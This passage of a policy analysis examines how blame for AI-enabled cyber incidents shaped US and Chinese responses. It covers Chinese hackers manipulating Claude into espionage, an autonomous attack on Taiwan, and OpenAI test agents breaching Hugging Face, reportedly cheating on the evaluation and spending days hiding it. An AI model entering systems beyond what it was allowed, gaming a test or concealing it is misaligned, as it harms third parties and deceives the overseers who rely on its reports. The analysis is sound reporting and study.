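These five versions would test the effect of nationality but not hostility, because the Chinese company causes an accident, and many of the crises that worry people are attacks. The researcher could add two versions in which the harm is deliberate. In one, the Chinese company disables the hospitals on its government's orders, and in the other, the American company disables them to sell them security software. The researcher could then test whether the gap between the Chinese and American versions is larger for attacks than for accidents. Detecting a 5-point difference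 between those two gaps would require roughly 3,140 people in each of the four groups, or about 12,500 in all.

A second round a week later could test whether people's policy views change when the blame shifts. Half of those who had read about the Chinese company would learn that investigators now blamed an American one, and the other half would learn only that the investigation was continuing. If support for faster development fell in the first group, the shift in blame would probably be the reason. If it did not fall, people might have formed a lasting view of AI policy within minutes of first hearing whom to blame.

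Even a well-run version would differ from a real crisis, because readers know that a story in a survey has not hurt anyone, and they have not heard politicians and companies argue about it for weeks. The experiment could show whether blame changes what people want. It could not settle the sceptics' complaint that officials choose the culprit to suit their policy, because the researcher chooses the culprit in the experiment.

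### Why opinion may not decide policy

Even if the experiment came out exactly as the claim predicts, a five-point shift in opinion might not change what the government does. American AI policy already differs from what large majorities say they want. In a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI and only 8% said it had done too much. Even among Republicans, 53% said too little. The AI Policy Institute found that just 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, yet proposals to do so keep coming up in Washington. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy fits public preferences worse than European or Chinese policy does.

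A crisis might matter more by changing how strongly people feel about AI rules. Voters can support these rules and still choose a candidate because of taxes or immigration, which lets politicians ignore them on AI. According to Jones, the Human Artistry Campaign calls AI protections "a vote-moving issue", but the group is campaigning for those protections. To show that the issue does move votes, a poll would have to ask people to weigh AI against other issues.

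Policymakers may also start from different views than the public. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, respondents with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did. Pischedda and colleagues cite studies in which foreign policy officials reacted to experiments much as the public did. Both findings could hold, since officials could start out less cautious about AI and still shift as much as the public when they hear that a rival is to blame.

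Politicians also influence the opinions that are supposed to constrain them. Shandler and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarah Kreps and Debak Das in which uncertainty reduced support for retaliating against a cyberattack, but agreement between the two parties about who was responsible restored some of that support. If leaders of both parties agreed to blame China for an AI attack, they could therefore create part of the public pressure they later cited as a reason to act.

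Public opinion often does not favor one response clearly enough to determine policy. Biden responded to SolarWinds with sanctions and expulsions. Sanctions had been popular in the December poll, but offensive retaliation had been just as popular, so he could have cited the same poll to justify that instead.

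## AI attacks blamed on Chinese hackers

No published experiment has tested whether people want faster AI development or stricter rules after an AI attack is blamed on China. But since November 2025, governments have had to respond to real attacks of this kind.

### The espionage campaign that used Claude

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had used its AI model, Claude, to spy on companies and governments. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. The hackers chose the targets and misled Claude about the purpose of the work, and Claude then did 80% to 90% of it. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details. In *China's AI-Enabled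 APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, Uren (2026) says the campaign looked like an experiment, and was noisy and error-prone but sometimes successful.

Anthropic said with high confidence that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave the reasons at a House hearing that December: the hackers hid behind a sophisticated network, their targets matched China's known interests, and they kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks and national holidays (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026, hearing transcript). This evidence is circumstantial, but leading committee members from both parties accepted the conclusion.

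The campaign could easily have become a double-blame case, since a foreign attacker had misused an American product. But the public learned about it from Anthropic, the product's maker, which was therefore the first to explain what caused it. Anthropic said that the hackers had manipulated a model with strong safeguards, and that it caught them within two weeks of their first confirmed attack.

Anthropic also defended its continued release of such models, arguing that the abilities that had helped the hackers also made Claude "crucial for cyber defense". Its own investigators had used Claude to analyse the attack. Royal Hansen of Google made a similar case at the hearing. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard everything, and Hansen thought AI could reverse this imbalance by finding and repairing flaws automatically. The argument is plausible, but both companies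 sell the AI they recommend for defence. Hansen also said that most successful attacks exploit old systems, and an organisation that has not replaced its old software may be slow to adopt AI as well.

### Murphy, LeCun and Sacks

Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, responded to the announcement by calling for tougher AI regulation. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher then at Meta, accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into supporting rules that would shut out open-source competitors, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation.

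Murphy, Sacks and LeCun do not seem to have changed their positions because of the attack. Axios (2025) reported that Murphy had argued five months earlier that the United States needed AI regulation to beat China, and had called the opposite argument a "fraud" by companies seeking profit. Sacks had attacked Anthropic's views on regulation in October, before the announcement. LeCun had long defended open models, and Meta had released several. This is consistent with the sceptics' view that people fit each new event to the policy they already prefer.

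LeCun's charge is only partly convincing. When Graham testified a month later, he asked for government testing of models, more sharing of threat information, and better AI tools for defenders. His written statement also supported light transparency rules for the largest developers. He did not ask for limits on open models, but he did ask for strict controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. The company had wanted those controls well before the attack.

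### What Congress asked

On November 26, three Republican chairmen on the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic, Google and a quantum-security company to testify. CyberScoop reported that their letter to Anthropic commended the company for disclosing the campaign. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said that if "the bad guys" were using AI to attack, the country should use it for defence too (House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025)). This is the closest a leading member came to the response the claim predicts, although using existing AI more widely is different from developing it faster.

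Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025), a Democrat and a Republican, sent six questions to the National Cyber Director, who coordinates federal policy on cyberattacks. They asked when Anthropic had notified the government, which agencies were investigating, and how Congress could help. They did not ask whether AI developers needed new legal duties.

The December 17 hearing produced little more. Nobody put forward a concrete legislative proposal, according to LaCasse's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. Andy Ogles, the Republican who chaired the hearing, said "This is not about slowing innovation." The senior Democrats mostly criticized Trump. Shri Thanedar attacked his decision to let China buy advanced chips, and Bennie Thompson complained about the staff cuts at CISA. Delia Ramirez, another Democrat, wanted limits on AI developers, but this was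 because she objected to the government's surveillance of immigrants, and she did not mention the Chinese hackers.

Blaming China may therefore have protected Anthropic from regulation, as half of the claim predicts. The company's openness may also have helped. Legislators had questioned Microsoft's president about failings found by a government board, but Anthropic had reported its own problem. Punishing it might have discouraged other companies from reporting theirs. The attack had also caused no damage that voters could see.

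### Chips for China, 25 days later

The Trump administration moved to loosen export controls after the attack was announced, although tightening them would have been an easy first step if anger at China had shaped policy. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, had prepared Senate testimony that called the attack "a harbinger, not an anomaly" and urged the administration not to sell China chips like Nvidia's H200 (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*). On December 8, less than a month after the announcement, Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers (Fortune, 2025).

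A person familiar with the deliberations told Bloomberg that Trump saw less risk in the sale because the Chinese company Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance (Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025)). The espionage campaign was not part of that explanation.

Graham made the best argument against the decision when he testified nine days later. He said the hackers had used an American model because it was better than any they had at home, and he credited export controls for that gap. Because the hackers were using its model, Anthropic could watch them and shut them out. If China had enough chips to train equally good models, its hackers would use Chinese models instead, and American companies "simply won't see the attacks coming."

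The annual defence act, which became law on December 18, also did little in response to the attack. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) describes a mixture of aims. One section requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by other countries, but a legislator had proposed it in March, eight months before Anthropic's announcement (Emerging Technology Observatory, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601*, 2025). Another removes certain foreign AI products, including DeepSeek's, from Pentagon systems. The law firm WilmerHale connects that measure to growing anxiety about Chinese-owned AI in general (*What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, 2025).

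Congress left the GAIN AI Act, which would have made American chipmakers serve domestic customers before selling to China, out of the bill but kept restrictions on investment in Chinese technology, according to MeriTalk. It also left out a renewal of the law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyberattacks, even though the renewal was a ready and suitable response to an attack blamed on Chinese hackers. That law was due to expire in January, and Thanedar had asked for a ten-year extension.

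By May 2026, Washington was even preparing to cooperate with Beijing. During Trump's summit in China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would establish an AI safety protocol, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead (Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*).

### Who attacked Taiwan?

The second case began in early July 2026, when AI agents spent four days breaking into Taiwanese government systems. Dream, an Israeli security company, found a large archive of the attackers' files online and published its findings on August 12. Liu reports in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* that the agents mapped 21 systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They also looked for weaknesses at the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies, but no disruption was reported.

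Dream called the attack "near-autonomous" but acknowledged that building the system had taken careful human work (CyberScoop, *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*). Cris Thomas, a security specialist, told Reuters that a capable person must still have chosen the target and set the objective.

Accounts of who was responsible varied with the speaker.

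| Speaker | What it said about the source |
|---|---|
| Dream | Named no group and would not identify the victim, but noted that the attackers' files contained simplified Chinese |
| Financial Times | Identified Taiwan as the victim and blamed "suspected Chinese hackers" |
| TechRadar | Stated in its summary that China had launched the attack |
| Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs | Said the attack came from an "overseas source" and did not mention China |

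The language is a clue because mainland China uses simplified characters and Taiwan uses traditional ones. But it cannot show whether the attackers worked for the Chinese government, and a careful attacker could have planted it. Within a day, TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* stated the suspicion as fact. Taipei Times (2026) more cautiously described the campaign as "believed to be linked to China".

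The ministry's silence may have been deliberate. It said it had fully investigated the source but did not disclose its findings (Focus Taiwan, *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*, 2026). Taiwan is usually willing to accuse China. In January, its National Security Bureau blamed Beijing for an average of 2.63 million cyberattacks a day on key infrastructure in 2025 (Blanchard and Satter, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, 2026). After blaming China for so many attacks, Taiwan would have gained little by adding one more, and doing so might have revealed how the investigators knew.

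There was no obvious maker to blame either, because the attackers had built their system from open-source software and Dream could not tell which AI model ran it. It may have been the kind of attack that Graham had warned about, which American companies would not see coming. But nobody has shown that the model was Chinese, let alone that it was trained on American chips, so the attack is poor evidence that the H200 sales were a mistake.

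The ministry introduced new security guidelines and closer monitoring of government systems, and explicitly presented them as a response to AI-assisted attacks. Its programme to reward people who find software flaws had opened for registration on July 1, before the ministry issued any warnings about the intrusion (Ministry of Digital Affairs). These measures were defensive and did not speed up AI development or impose duties on AI companies.

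### DeepSeek's hackers and an older network

Later that August, the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using DeepSeek and other open-source models (NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*). The groups may also have had more staff or new orders, so the timing does not prove that AI caused the increase. TeamT5 could not always identify which model the groups had used (OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*).

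When Chinese hackers use a Chinese model, blaming the model's maker is nearly the same as blaming the rival country. American regulators can't license DeepSeek, so the obvious response is to exclude its products. Congress had barred them from the Pentagon eight months earlier. That may protect the Pentagon's data, but it doesn't stop hackers in China from running the model.

On August 26 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind QScan, a tool for finding weak systems, and QTRouter, a network for hiding where attacks came from. According to Lee (2026) in *Dark models*, the group behind them worked for a Chinese company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. The group's targets included NASA and the US Senate. The seizure was ordinary law enforcement against a foreign attacker, of the kind that followed earlier cyberattacks,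 though it looks like a response to Dream's findings because it came two weeks after them. The group had been active since 2018, and people had designed its tools years before anyone gave such work to AI agents.

### Why there was no clear acceleration

The main measures that followed these incidents had the following effects.

| Measure | Effect | Connection with the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional letters and hearing, late 2025 | No new law | Legislators cited the Claude campaign |
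| H200 sales, December 2025 | Looser export controls | The reported reason was Huawei's progress |
| Defence act, December 2025 | Security guidance and limits on Chinese AI products | The guidance was older, and the limits reflected wider worries about Chinese AI |
| Taiwan's guidelines and monitoring, August 2026 | Stronger defence | The ministry cited the July attack |
| Seizure of QScan and QTRouter, August 2026 | Disruption of an attacker | It concerned a campaign that began in 2018 |

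None of these made a country develop AI faster. A House amendment in June 2026 might have done so, but it only proposed that officials assess a centralised, highly secure government project to build artificial general intelligence (House Rules Committee), and a congressional commission had already recommended something more ambitious in 2024. Trump announced a new agency, the AI Force, in September, but Lee describes it as a response to industry leaders who wanted to slow down.

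Uncertain attribution might explain the muted reaction in Taiwan, but not in Washington, where both parties accepted that China was behind the Claude campaign. Uncertainty may matter more in future, because AI can make one attacker's work harder to recognise. Uren describes a group, probably Chinese, that seems to have used AI to write many different spying programs.

Low visible harm better explains the weak reaction. The known damage was limited to stolen data, nobody died, and Salt Typhoon, a far larger Chinese intrusion, had already faded from public attention. But a strong reaction does not require harm. DeepSeek's R1 model hurt nobody when it came out in January 2025, and American officials still used it to argue against regulation.

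The race was also well under way. The administration had published an AI plan called "Winning the Race" in July 2025, four months before Anthropic's announcement, so an attack had less room to change its direction. This explanation is probably true, but it is hard to test because it could account for almost any failure to find an effect. If the attack had made officials more impatient, at least one programme should have received more money or an earlier deadline, and somebody should have cited the attack as the reason. The explanation also doesn't account for Trump's later decision to let China buy better chips.

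The kind of threat may matter more than any of these factors. The Soviet atomic test and Sputnik alarmed Americans because they showed a rival catching up or pulling ahead. In the Claude campaign, Chinese hackers went to great trouble to use an American model, which suggested that China was still behind. According to Uren, Washington reacted much faster when American companies complained about distillation, in which Chinese developers trained their models on the answers of American ones. Distillation caused less obvious harm than espionage, but it threatened the American lead.

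## The OpenAI breach of Hugging Face: blame in Washington and Beijing

In July 2026, OpenAI's models entered the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face without authorization while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. No outsider was to blame, unlike in the Claude campaign, which Chinese hackers carried out. OpenAI confirmed the breach on July 21. It said the models had become "hyperfocused" on solving an internal evaluation, according to *Who's watching the machines?* (杨, 2026), a commentary in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. In September, an OpenAI spokesperson called the breach an important moment for AI safety and a warning about increasingly capable AI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

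The Hugging Face breach is the clearest case so far of an AI incident being blamed on the technology's maker. There was no attacker to share the blame, and OpenAI accepted that its own models were responsible. People could still disagree about what had failed at OpenAI. The word "hyperfocused" describes a machine that went further than anyone wanted, which Stone would call a mechanical cause. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, blamed the company's leaders and called their conduct "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

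### A bill within two days

The AI Kill Switch Act followed on July 23, sponsored in the House by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes its two main provisions. Developers of the most powerful AI systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm.

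According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if the operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them the year before. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days. They could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order.

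The bill would impose real duties on the kind of company that people blamed, but it might not have applied to the breach. It covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems that a company offers to third parties. The breach began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the harm happened outside the test, since Hugging Face had never agreed to take part, but the bill would still not cover an unreleased model. The revenue condition also seems to exclude any new system during its first year on sale. The chemical-plant rule that followed the explosion in West, Texas, similarly did not cover ammonium nitrate, the chemical that had exploded.

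Two days is very little time to write a bill, so Lieu and Moran may well have had much of it ready. Lieu already wanted federal rules before the breach. He had helped lead a House task force on AI in the previous Congress, and in December 2025 he said that federal rules could replace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard". Still, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) describes the breach as the bill's trigger. It also notes that the Trump administration would decide when to use the shutdown power. A president who thought the danger was imaginary could therefore leave the power unused.

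Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, developed a second bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, from a draft they had published in June, a month before the breach. It would set up federal oversight of the most advanced AI. As introduced, it would also stop states from adding new obligations on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan published a revised outline that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, but the text of the revised bill had not appeared by the end of the month.

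### Seven weeks to an investigation

Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI on September 10. He accused the company of leaving important details out of its late-August technical report and of giving outside investigators too little information. He requested internal communications and the reasoning behind its leaders' decisions by October 1, and asked who would be liable "when AI goes rogue". On the same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models' risks.

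By then, seven weeks had passed since OpenAI's admission. Just two days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI behave as intended, replied that he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years. Hawley cited these warnings in his letter.

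It is therefore hard to say how much of September's activity was a response to the breach. Both events led people to blame the makers, but the resignation was a warning about future models and did not involve a new accident. The breach may have made legislators take Coxon more seriously, or they might have largely forgotten the breach if Coxon had not resigned. The late-August reports on the breach also gave Hawley new facts to ask about.

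The most drastic proposal came the same week, when Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, was to sponsor it in the House.

On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that the breach had violated the state's law against unauthorised access to computers. The group sought an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but did not seek money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

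A court can act without Congress, so the suit was a faster way to seek a binding limit. But it relied on a law written for human intruders. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that criminal laws usually require proof of a person's intent, which is difficult when a machine acts on its own. He thought negligence and product-liability law might already cover some cases. He also suggested strict liability, under which companies would pay even if they had been careful, for injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure caused by AI agents.

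### The Senate hearing

Ohm was speaking at "Rogue AI", a hearing that Hawley's subcommittee held on September 30. Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test and that some 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had also found ways to cheat on the test, then spent days trying to hide it.

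Hawley favoured a rule for such cases: "if you break it, you pay for it." Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the research organisation Apollo Research, recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development. He called recent incidents "our warning shots" and said the world might be less lucky next time.

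China came up when the witnesses described a future in which AI systems build their successors with little human supervision. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican who had co-signed the letter about the Claude campaign, wanted development to continue with stronger safeguards, saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause."

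Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, disagreed. He asked why a country that severely restricts the internet and social media would suddenly allow "AI rogue agents to go crazy" in its tightly controlled economy and society.

These senators disagreed about what China would do next, but none of them blamed it for the breach. Their disagreement did not follow party lines, since Peters and Gallego are both Democrats. In the dispute over phone networks, by contrast, almost everyone blamed China and the parties disagreed about regulation.

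The Claude campaign of 2025 is the closest comparison for the congressional response. In both cases an American company's AI broke into other organisations' systems, and the president and the Congress were the same. After the Claude campaign, House committee chairmen commended Anthropic for disclosing it, and nobody at the main hearing proposed specific legislation. After the Hugging Face breach, House members had a bill ready in two days, and senators investigated OpenAI and discussed making it liable. As the claim predicts, the incident blamed on the maker produced more demands for regulation.

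The comparison has weaknesses. People directed the Claude campaign, but the agents in July attacked without orders, which might have frightened legislators no matter who was responsible. AI had also become more capable in the eight months between the incidents, and midterm elections were approaching. Neither incident has led to a new law, so the difference is in what legislators proposed.

### The makers ask to slow down

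On September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced AI. He promised that Anthropic would give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, agreed with the call. Altman said the leading companies might be close to announcing a pact.

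This was unusual, since technology companies had often used the race with China to argue against limits. Sceptics could still see self-interest in it. If every leading company slowed down together, none would lose ground to the others, and if the pact became a set of expensive rules, smaller competitors might find it harder to catch up. But several of the companies' own researchers were saying publicly that the technology might kill everyone, and Amodei had asked for outside testing long before the breach, so there is no strong reason to doubt that the fear was real.

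On September 18, customers sued the companies in federal court in California over their agreement, alleging that coordinating a slowdown broke antitrust law and would make their paid AI subscriptions less valuable. The customers did not object to the companies asking Washington for regulation or an antitrust exemption. If the customers are right, a company may slow down alone, but companies need the government's help to slow down together.

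David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) interprets this as support for a slowdown. His advice is also convenient for someone who opposes regulation, since it leaves the government with nothing to do, and it overlooks the antitrust risk for companies that act together.

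Trump refused. He called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president (Pantazi, 2026, *Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force"*). In a poll released that week, 63% of American adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity.

### What became of the AI Force

On September 19 Trump announced he was forming an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force, the military branch Congress created in his first term. He wrote that the government would not "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, and would deal with bad behaviour through the existing courts. He gave few details of the new body's duties, budget or place in the government.

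*Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026) reports that the announcement surprised Trump's own advisers. Curi's sources expected Trump to appoint somebody with ties to Silicon Valley who could improve AI's image. Trump wanted to shift the argument from safety to the economic benefits of building data centres, and to portray people who wanted a slowdown as "doomers".

Trump's announcement of the AI Force was mostly about the economy and domestic politics, although the name suggested a military programme to outbuild a rival. He predicted that AI could eventually make up as much as 25% of the American economy, said the campaign against data centres had largely failed, and accused Democrats of attacking AI. China was a fairly small part of his stated reasoning. He wrote that the United States was "leading China, and the rest of the World" and that he intended to keep it that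 way.

Ten days later the White House announced an executive order and an accord with the industry. Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

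Vetting under Trump's June order was also voluntary for developers, Newsday reported. But that order dealt with national security risks in models about to go on sale, while the accord also dealt with how companies run themselves, which is a modest change in the direction the claim predicts. The accord came only 15 days after Trump had rejected the need for any guardrail except himself, so the pressure on developers had probably had some effect. The White House's December 31 deadline for hiring outside safety auditors also makes the promises somewhat firmer than a signature alone.

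On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his new AI adviser and head of a "Super Intelligence Force". Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", so this appears to be the AI Force under a new name. The new force, which Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) calls a task force, was to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies. Its members include Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's head of research, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

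The planned new Space Force had become a committee of existing officials with a coordinating role. Trump said it would ensure that America continued to lead the world, but meeting religious organisations and consumer groups does not speed up AI development. The committee is therefore weak evidence of acceleration, and it has no announced power to regulate.

The choice of an intelligence chief is a little surprising, since the recent accident was American. Clayton previously ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he has experience as a regulator. But in a September interview with CNBC, he called AI a "national security issue" and argued against a pause because other countries were still developing the technology.

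The main American responses had made the following progress by the beginning of December.

| Response | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require a way to shut down powerful AI and let the government order its use | In a House committee since July |
| FRONTIER Act | Set up federal oversight of advanced AI and limit state rules | Introduced, with its sponsors revising the limits on states |
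| Sanders and Casar's proposal | Ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI until a regulator sets rules | Announced in September, not law |
| California lawsuit | Bar OpenAI's agents from entering other systems without permission | Filed September 29, and OpenAI rejects the allegations |
| Industry accord | Establish internal controls, audits and board oversight | Signed September 29, but voluntary |
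| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate the government's dealings with the industry and the public | Announced October 4 under Clayton |

Congress had passed none of the bills. Lieu wants his bill to pass before the current Congress ends in January, and said in November that it "can be done in a lame duck session", the weeks between an election and the new Congress. If it doesn't pass by then, he will be in a better position to try again, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on November 18 and their party takes control of the House in January. He is also drafting a broader bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

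### Can China block regulation without being blamed?

The restraint model helps explain how China could affect the response to an American accident. As before, S is the gain from shared restraint, L is the loss from holding back alone, and p is the chance that the rival holds back too. Suppose L is 20, and the breach made the shared danger look twice as bad, raising S from 10 to 20. The value of restraint then depends on p, which here is how likely a senator thinks Beijing is to hold back.

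| Chance that China also holds back (p) | Value of restraint before the breach | Value after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −11 | −8 |
| 0.6 | −2 | +4 |

After the breach, a senator who put p at 0.6 would switch from racing to restraint, while one who put it at 0.3 would still want to race, even if both were equally angry with OpenAI. Gallego in effect argued that p is higher than his colleagues thought. Ernst seemed to put it close to zero, and at zero the value of restraint is −20 however dangerous the technology looks. China can therefore stop a crisis blamed on the technology's maker from leading to a slowdown, even though nobody accuses China of causing the crisis.

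Peters is the best example. He took the danger seriously and said the difficulty was China's likely response. Clayton objected to a pause on similar grounds. Both men seem to have made the argument sincerely, since neither was defending OpenAI.

Trump's position is different. If the danger is a hoax, S is zero, and holding back gains nothing even if China is certain to do the same. His refusal therefore did not depend on what China would do. He had used the China argument against the draft AI order in May, but by September he had several other reasons for opposing limits, and his opposition had not changed much.

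Competition with China is also a much better argument against a pause than against a shutdown switch. The simple model leaves out the benefits a country gets from its own rules whatever its rival does. An American company that can turn off a dangerous system protects Americans even if no Chinese company can do the same. Suppose a switch is worth 3 at home, and the competitive disadvantage subtracts 1 if China does not require a switch too. With p at 0.3, the expected value is 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3, so even a senator who distrusts Beijing should support it. Ernst's call for stronger safeguards without a pause is consistent with this.

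The lack of a law therefore needs other explanations. Congress had been slow to act on AI for years. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it, but Congress did little to follow up, according to ABC News. The proposal was partly meant to speed up AI development, so congressional inaction can hold back development as well as regulation. Disagreement over whether federal law should override state laws has also delayed AI bills. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further.

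The administration had powers to restrict AI companies and was willing to use them against a domestic developer. Ma reports that the Commerce Department temporarily limited exports of Anthropic's most advanced models, and that the Defense Department tried to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk until a judge ruled against it. The administration did not use comparable powers against OpenAI after the breach, which suggests that its choices mattered at least as much as the lack of a suitable law.

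### The view from Beijing

To Chinese officials, OpenAI is both the developer that lost control of its models and a leading company from a rival country, so the claim doesn't clearly predict how they would respond. They might want stricter rules for AI companies in general if they mostly saw the breach as a company's carelessness, or want China to catch up if they mostly saw it as a sign of American power.

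Beijing Review's August 3 commentary mostly blamed AI developers. It called the breach a "chilling first" and criticised the global AI industry for putting speed and innovation before safety. It argued that companies should abandon "development first, protection later" and that countries needed shared rules. An American advocate of regulation might write something similar.

But the commentary also used the breach to criticize the United States. It contrasted American self-regulation with the European Union's laws, mentioned the reported American use of AI in a military strike in Venezuela, and objected to "small yard, high fence" barriers, the usual phrase for US technology restrictions. It credited Chinese AI security technology with stopping the breach, without identifying the technology or explaining how it helped. Editors at a state magazine have an obvious reason to present the breach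 as a problem that an American company caused and a Chinese one solved.

In mid-September the security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, that two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen was warning about how the models could be used against Chinese infrastructure, not blaming anyone for the Hugging Face breach.

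Chen's list of risks shows how differently a Chinese security official may understand AI safety. His first item was the threat to China's political system from people using AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. He also complained about American technology controls and closed models. He didn't discuss China's own use of AI in hacking, although the Taiwan intrusion had been in the news a month before and Anthropic had just reported on a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to look for software flaws.

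Other reports suggest that Beijing's concern was genuine. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) quotes Kevin Xu, who runs an American technology hedge fund, as seeing "more similarities than differences" between the two countries' AI safety problems. An investor's opinion is not evidence of what officials think, but President Xi Jinping has also said, most recently to Trump, that AI must stay under human control. Thorbecke's opinion column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports this remark, but also that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering". According to Thorbecke, Beijing sees calls to slow AI down as an attempt to hold China back.

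The two governments therefore had similar suspicions. Ernst thought that China would keep going if America paused, and officials in Beijing thought that Americans wanted a pause to stay ahead. In the restraint model, each put a low value on p. Trump gave Beijing another reason for its low value in September, when he publicly ruled out the slowdown that American companies were asking for.

### Did China add controls or speed up?

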